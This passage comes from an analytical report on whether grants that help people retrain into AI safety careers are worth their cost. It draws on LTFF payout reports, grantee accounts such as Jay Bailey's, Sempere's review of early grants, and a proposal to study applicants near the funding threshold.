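where p is the chance that the person makes a lasting contribution, d is the share of that contribution due to the grant, V is its value after subtracting the person's later pay, and C is the cost of the grant. If C is $70,000, V is $1 million and d is 0.5, then p must exceed 14%, or about one in seven. If V is $10 million, 1.4% is enough. But if the person would probably have made the move anyway, so that d is only 0.1, p must exceed 70%.

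A V of $1 million is more generous than it looks, because V is the value of someone's work minus what they cost. Eth's $1 million is what a researcher costs, and a researcher whose work is worth exactly that has a V of zero. To have a V of $1 million, someone paid $100,000 a year has to do work worth about $200,000 a year. Eth made a similar point about people right at the margin, though he thought very few were exactly there.

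Some grants only bring forward a move that was certain to happen. If the person's work is worth $100,000 a year after subtracting their pay, starting six months earlier is worth $50,000. A $70,000 grant would have to bring the move forward by more than eight months to be worth its cost. It is unclear whether Bryce Cai's grant, which saved him several months, met that standard, because Coefficient Giving has not said how much it paid him. BlueDot Impact accepts better timing as a reason for a grant. On these figures, that makes sense if the delay would have been a year or two, but much less sense if it would have been a few months, unless the grant is small.

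The formula also leaves out the risk of harm. A person who learns machine learning on a safety grant may use it to make AI more capable, and Zhang asked rejected applicants not to take jobs doing this at leading AI companies. When donors asked for a guarantee that the LTFF would not fund harmful work, its managers said they couldn't give strong assurances.

### Who applies, and who already said no

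Zhang's work on "adverse selection" raises doubts about how well a funder can estimate p. He used the term for projects that looked good at first but that the LTFF rejected, often because it had learned something surprising in private. Many later got money from other funders or private donors. A funder who doesn't know why others said no can make more than its share of bad grants.

Retraining grants are probably vulnerable to this. The strongest career-changers may find jobs without a grant and never apply, while people whom employers have rejected for good reasons keep looking for funding. Suppose a funder estimates from an application that the applicant has a 20% chance of making a lasting contribution, but only 10% of people who send such applications do. With the figures above, the grant would seem clearly worthwhile but would cost more than its expected benefit.

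Paying 70% only partly solves the problem. It discourages well-paid people who have little interest in the work, but also well-paid people who would be good at it, and it does little to deter someone with no other offers. Checking references should help more, because former colleagues may know what the application leaves out, but a newcomer from another industry may not know anyone the funder trusts.

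Zhang drew mostly on his own experience as a grantmaker, so his examples show that the problem is real but not how common it is. Short trials also limit the damage, as long as the funder is willing to stop paying when one goes badly.

### Whether people or organizations are scarce

The value of another trained person also depends on what the field lacks, and two funders disagreed about that in 2026. While designing its transition grants, BlueDot Impact wrote that the biggest bottleneck was getting the right people to commit fully, rather than ideas or funding. When EA Funds launched TAIF in August, it thought the field already had plenty of programs for people and wrote, "What's scarce is organizations."

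If BlueDot is right, a capable new person adds most of the value of their work. If EA Funds is right, that person may be competing for a limited number of jobs and adds only the difference between their work and the next-best candidate's. If that difference is a fifth of the value of their work, V falls from $1 million to $200,000, and the $70,000 grant needs a 70% chance of success instead of 14%.

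Both funders had something to promote, since BlueDot was about to offer grants to people changing careers and EA Funds was raising money for a fund that starts organizations. Neither gave figures on vacancies or hiring. EA Funds cited an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that fortunes made in AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to philanthropy. That much money would probably lower funding thresholds and make a $70,000 trial look cheap, but it would not create jobs for retrained people unless organizations existed to hire them.

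The two views are closest on founders. EA Funds wrote that organizations need founders as much as money, and that good ones are hard to find. An experienced manager who could start or run a safety organization would be valuable on either view. This is probably the best argument for giving mid-career applicants some preference over new graduates, although it only helps those willing to build or lead something. A software engineer hoping to become a junior researcher has a much stronger case if BlueDot is right.

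TAIF can still pay for training, but EA Funds lists training with infrastructure such as field-building, so it may mostly intend to fund training programs rather than individuals who want six months of study.

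## What is known about how grantees fared

No funder seems to have published what share of its retraining grantees went on to work in AI safety. Outsiders have lists of grants, a few people's stories and one attempt to score the LTFF's early grants.

### What the LTFF's lists show

The payout report by Zhang and colleagues includes grants for people moving into AI safety. Several involve interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally.

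| Grantee | Amount | Length | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nathaniel Monson | $70,000 | Six months | Study for a move into alignment research, solve a known open problem in interpretability, draft a proposal for a paper |
| Anonymous | $63,242 | Six months | Learn linear algebra and probability theory, do independent interpretability research, join an AI Safety Camp project |
| Philip Quirke | $61,000 | Six months | Speed up a "career pivot" into AI safety, produce a paper and software tools |
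| Anonymous | $48,000 | Six months | Learn technical alignment, do independent interpretability research |
| Dillon Bowen | $30,000 | Six months | Move into an AI safety career while working on safety projects |
| Bart Bussmann | $9,057 | Two months | Test suitability for alignment research, choose a direction, write up the experience |

Zhang and colleagues don't describe these people's earlier careers, so it is unclear how many were mid-career. Quirke's "pivot" implies that he had a career to leave. If the fund followed its 70% rule and paid for nothing else, Monson's grant implies pay of about $200,000 a year, and the first anonymous grant about $180,000. But the managers could base the 70% on industry pay for similar work, so these may not be the grantees' former salaries.

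Most of the descriptions come from the applications, so they describe what grantees planned to do. Zhang and colleagues report no results for any of the six, but they do for Gabriel Mukobi, the Stanford student, who was accepted by four of the six doctoral programs he applied to. His grant was one of a few they chose to highlight, and they warned that these were probably not typical.

Many grantees are also missing from the lists or unnamed. In this period, 25 grantees whose grants totaled $790,251 asked the fund to withhold their names, and another 13 whose grants totaled $529,819 asked it to leave their grants out of the public report. Over the previous sixteen months, according to Bergal and colleagues, 52 grantees whose grants totaled $1.41 million had asked to be left out. Linch Zhang suspected that some people wanted anonymity just because having a public funder can be annoying. Someone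 who might need to go back to their old industry has a stronger reason. An outsider trying to trace every grantee would therefore be unable to identify some of them, perhaps including a disproportionate number of the experienced ones.

### Jay Bailey's five months

Jay Bailey has described his LTFF grant in unusual detail, though he was barely mid-career when he applied. He had worked as a software engineer for three and a half years, first at Amazon and then in senior jobs elsewhere. His computer science degree included little mathematics, and his only experience of machine learning was half of an online course.

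He spent days worrying about how much to ask for. He gave the fund three figures, at 50%, 75% and 100% of his contractor earnings, and said he didn't expect the highest. The fund paid 75%, slightly above its usual rate, and added money for tutoring and computing.

Bailey's grant was for six months of study. He had planned about 25 hours of concentrated work a week and managed about 20, though weeks ranged from 15 to 30. The grant paid 75% of a contractor's pay, which a skeptical donor might think is a lot for 20 hours a week. Bailey felt guilty about it too, but he was happy with what he had learned and thought that mattered more than the hours.

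Some of his choices would be useful to other engineers. He had expected to need a full course in linear algebra before he used PyTorch, a software library for machine learning. After talking to the charity AI Safety Support and to people at labs where he hoped to work, he cut many of the prerequisites he had planned and learned the mathematics alongside the programming. He paid tutors and thought they were good value, because their fees were small compared with the cost of replacing his salary. After a couple of months on reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding them, he switched to transformers, the design behind modern language models. His plan had left room for a subject he would choose later.

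Five months after his LTFF grant began, MATS invited Bailey to Berkeley for two months of full-time research under Owain Evans. At least three of the others in his group were doctoral students from top-20 universities. MATS paid a stipend, so Bailey planned to finish the remaining six to eight weeks of his grant afterward rather than be paid twice for the same work.

Bailey hoped to become a research engineer at a safety organization. If that failed, he planned to apply for another grant and try independent interpretability research. In June 2023, the LTFF awarded $50,000 through AI Safety Support for him to spend six months on another researcher's interpretability project, which looks closer to his second choice. The first grant had helped him become a paid researcher, but he still depended on grants.

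Bailey thought the same progress would have taken him "a lot longer" without the money. He wrote his account just after winning a place at MATS, and people whose six months were unsuccessful have less reason to publish one.

### The successes Coefficient Giving chose

Coefficient Giving's program page lists four past recipients. All of them now work in or near AI safety, including Alexandra Souly, a former Microsoft engineer.

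Bryce Cai, who co-founded a computational biology startup, reconsidered his career in 2023 after a period of ill health. His grant covered living expenses and included a week's visit to Constellation, an AI safety research center in Berkeley. He planned to work through introductory projects on several research topics, but dropped the plan when SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, offered him an internship. According to Coefficient Giving, he built a test of how well AI agents can use biology software to design proteins, and SecureBio hired him full-time.

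Robi Rahman spent three years working in order to donate ("earning to give") before he decided to change direction. During his four months of part-time study and internships, he built a program that identifies endangered animals for a conservation charity, then did research and writing for Stanford's annual AI Index Report. He worked as a data scientist at the research group Epoch AI from 2023 to 2025 and is now on the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

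These stories show how a transition can work. All four people, and Bailey, spent time working with an established organization or research program before they settled in the field. This is weak evidence that such work helps, because people whose transitions failed may have done internships too.

The stories don't establish a success rate. If the program had supported 200 people, four successes would show that at least 2% succeeded, but the true figure could be 2% or 90%, since no one would expect the funder to publish every success or any failures. The stories also don't show how much the grants contributed. Cai estimates that his grant saved him several months, which implies that he would have changed careers anyway.

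### Sempere's count

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) is the most systematic public attempt to judge LTFF grants. Nuño Sempere started with the 28 grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, so every grantee had had at least two years to produce something. He set aside five, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. For the rest, he briefly searched Google and two forums, occasionally wrote to the grantee, and judged the result against what he would have expected.

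| Result | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere called this a success rate of 30 to 40%, which he found disappointing, though he thought it might be about right for a fund that takes risks. His table suggests a higher figure, since 11 of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected. Those 11 received 41% of the money. If all six grants in the last row also went well, the share of successful grants would be 74%. That is possible, because when he followed up on some of the grantees who had left little trace online, he found they had done unpublished or hard-to-find work.

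These figures cover every kind of grant, including one for YouTube videos and one for a community center in Moscow. The April 2019 round included the retraining grant to Orpheus Lummis, but Sempere kept most of his verdicts on individual grants private to avoid embarrassing people, so there is no separate figure for retraining. He also measured success against expectations, so a small study grant could meet modest expectations without leading to a career.

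Sempere's most relevant finding is that grantees seemed to do much better if they had already done the kind of work they proposed, which most people who are retraining haven't. He thought this pointed toward a system in which people first show what they can do unpaid and get funding later, though he noted that it has drawbacks. One obvious drawback is that it favors people who can afford to work unpaid, which is harder with a mortgage and children.

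### The evaluation that the LTFF promised

In 2023 a reader of the payout report by Bergal and colleagues asked what fraction of upskilling grantees were doing useful work in the field several years later. Someone replying for the fund wrote that it didn't have "much data on the effects of these grants several years out" because it had been making them for only a year or two. But they thought that "people often move into doing impactful work pretty quickly" afterward.

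The reader pointed out that Lummis had received a grant in 2019. The fund's representative accepted the correction and said the fund had started making large numbers of such grants more recently. The fund's growth supports this. According to Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, it made 34 grants of all kinds in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023.

The representative also said that the fund was already working on retrospective evaluations, particularly of upskilling grants, and wanted outside groups to do most of them to reduce bias. It hoped to share data within a few months. Some "lightweight" internal checks had suggested that the grants often helped speed people up.

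The evaluation does not seem to have appeared. Caleb Parikh's August 2026 announcement, *Closing the LTFF*, contains no results for upskilling grants. By then the large group from 2022 was about four years old, so the delay was no longer a good excuse for the lack of results. If the main benefit was speed, donors also needed to know how many months a typical grant saved.

The fund's managers knew this was a weakness. Linch Zhang and colleagues held a question session in September 2023, where Zhang wrote that funders like the LTFF ought to have "careful retroactive evaluations" but weren't competent enough to do them. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda asked how often people returned money because they had found a job while upskilling. Zhang replied that it sometimes happened and left the numbers to a better-informed colleague, but nobody posted any. A count of these refunds would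 have been an easy first measure of success, since the fund must have known who returned money.

*Review of past grants*, an outside look through the EA Funds database, also complained that there were payout reports but few reports on outcomes. Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* recommended the fund to donors partly because it had high-quality applicants, which is a reason to expect good results but doesn't show that the fund achieved them.

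### Training programs have the same problem

In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in its programs audited what 17 talent programs, including MATS, AI Safety Camp and BlueDot Impact, had published about their own effects. These programs mostly run courses and fellowships, so the audit does not directly cover retraining grants, but the programs and the grants are both meant to bring people into the field.

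None of the 17 had published a comparison group, though the auditor would have accepted any of a follow-up of rejected applicants, a set of similar people who hadn't taken part, or random assignment. Only two had published the response rate for the surveys behind their claims, and only one had published its full cost per outcome. BlueDot stated that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define the term or say how many graduates the figure covered.

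MATS was among the more open programs. In its alumni survey, which 46% answered, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without any stipend. The auditor thought these people were also the most likely to have entered the field without MATS. Funders could ask retraining grantees the same question, though those who hope for more money might not answer frankly.

The audit covered only published evidence, so a program with good private data would look no better than one with none. MATS replied that Coefficient Giving had investigated its impact in detail several times without publishing the results. Coefficient Giving may also know more about its own grantees than it has disclosed. MATS also said its main aim was to get talented people into the field faster, whether or not they would have entered it eventually. In an earlier survey, 10% of MATS alumni thought the program had sped up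 a publication by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months.

The audit quickly prompted ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps and wasn't among the 17, to publish an impact assessment it had previously used only for fundraising. ML4Good also said it would try to follow up rejected applicants for its next cohort.

### Comparing people just above and below the threshold

Funders could estimate the effect of these grants much better using records they probably already have. Suppose the LTFF funded applications that scored above 2.5. A researcher could take everyone who applied to retrain and scored between 2.3 and 2.7, and find out what they were doing two or three years after the decision. The fund's managers thought these people were about equally promising, but only those above 2.5 received grants. If 55% of the funded group and 40% of the rejected group were in AI safety,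 the grants probably raised the share working in the field by about 15 percentage points.

Statisticians call the full version a regression discontinuity design. Researchers also use data on applicants further from the threshold to estimate how success normally rises with the score, then check for an extra jump at the threshold.

The method works only if small differences in score are mostly luck, and some evidence suggests they are. A senior researcher rated the promise of 60 junior AI safety researchers on a ten-point scale and later rated them again. The average rating hardly changed, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points. The two researchers who did best had initially been described as "somewhat above average" and "below average".

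The LTFF's records would be especially useful because its funding threshold changed, so a researcher could compare people who had the same score but got different answers in different years. The job market also changed between those years, which would make the comparison less reliable. In mid-2023 the fund put roughly the bottom 40% of the grants above its threshold on hold, and those applicants' progress while they waited would give some evidence of how much harm a delay does. EA Funds continued after the LTFF ended, so the scores presumably still exist.

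The biggest obstacle is the small number of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 55%, a study needs about 170 people on each side of the funding cutoff. BlueDot's 84 Career Transition Grants would be too few, and most were presumably not close calls. With 30 people on each side, a measured gain of 15 points would be consistent with anything from a loss of 10 to a gain of 40. Funders could combine their records, but they would have to agree on which grants were comparable.

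Rejected applicants may also find money elsewhere. If 40% of them got a similar grant from another funder, a true effect of 15 points would appear as 9 points, and the study would need about 480 people in each group to detect it. The smaller figure is still the right one for a donor to a single fund, because it measures what that fund's money added, but it would understate what the field would lose if every funder stopped.

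Finding people should be fairly easy, since many list their jobs and papers online. But Sempere's experience suggests that a researcher would have to write to the others rather than count them as failures. The funder would also need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their applications this way.

It is harder to agree on what success means. The auditor suggested counting grantees as successes if they were working full-time on AI safety eighteen months after the decision. It is unclear whether Cai meets that standard, because he works on AI for a biosecurity organization. Bussmann's grant was meant to test whether he was suited to research. If such a test shows after two months that someone should keep their old job, it has served its purpose, but the study would count the grant as a failure. Funders could also disagree about someone who joins a leading AI company, with one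 seeing a success and another a harm. For grants that mainly help people move into safety work sooner, the number of months until a person's first safety job would be a better measure than whether they ever got one.

Researchers would also need to ask employers whom they would have hired instead, since someone equally good may have been available. The auditor found no program that had published an answer.

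Some people who run training programs had a different objection to comparing applicants near the funding threshold. They expect most of the benefit to come from a few exceptional participants, who are rarely near it. The auditor replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the money may make more difference to borderline applicants. Both could be right. A comparison at the threshold can't measure the value of a whole program, but it would help a funder decide whether to make another ten grants.
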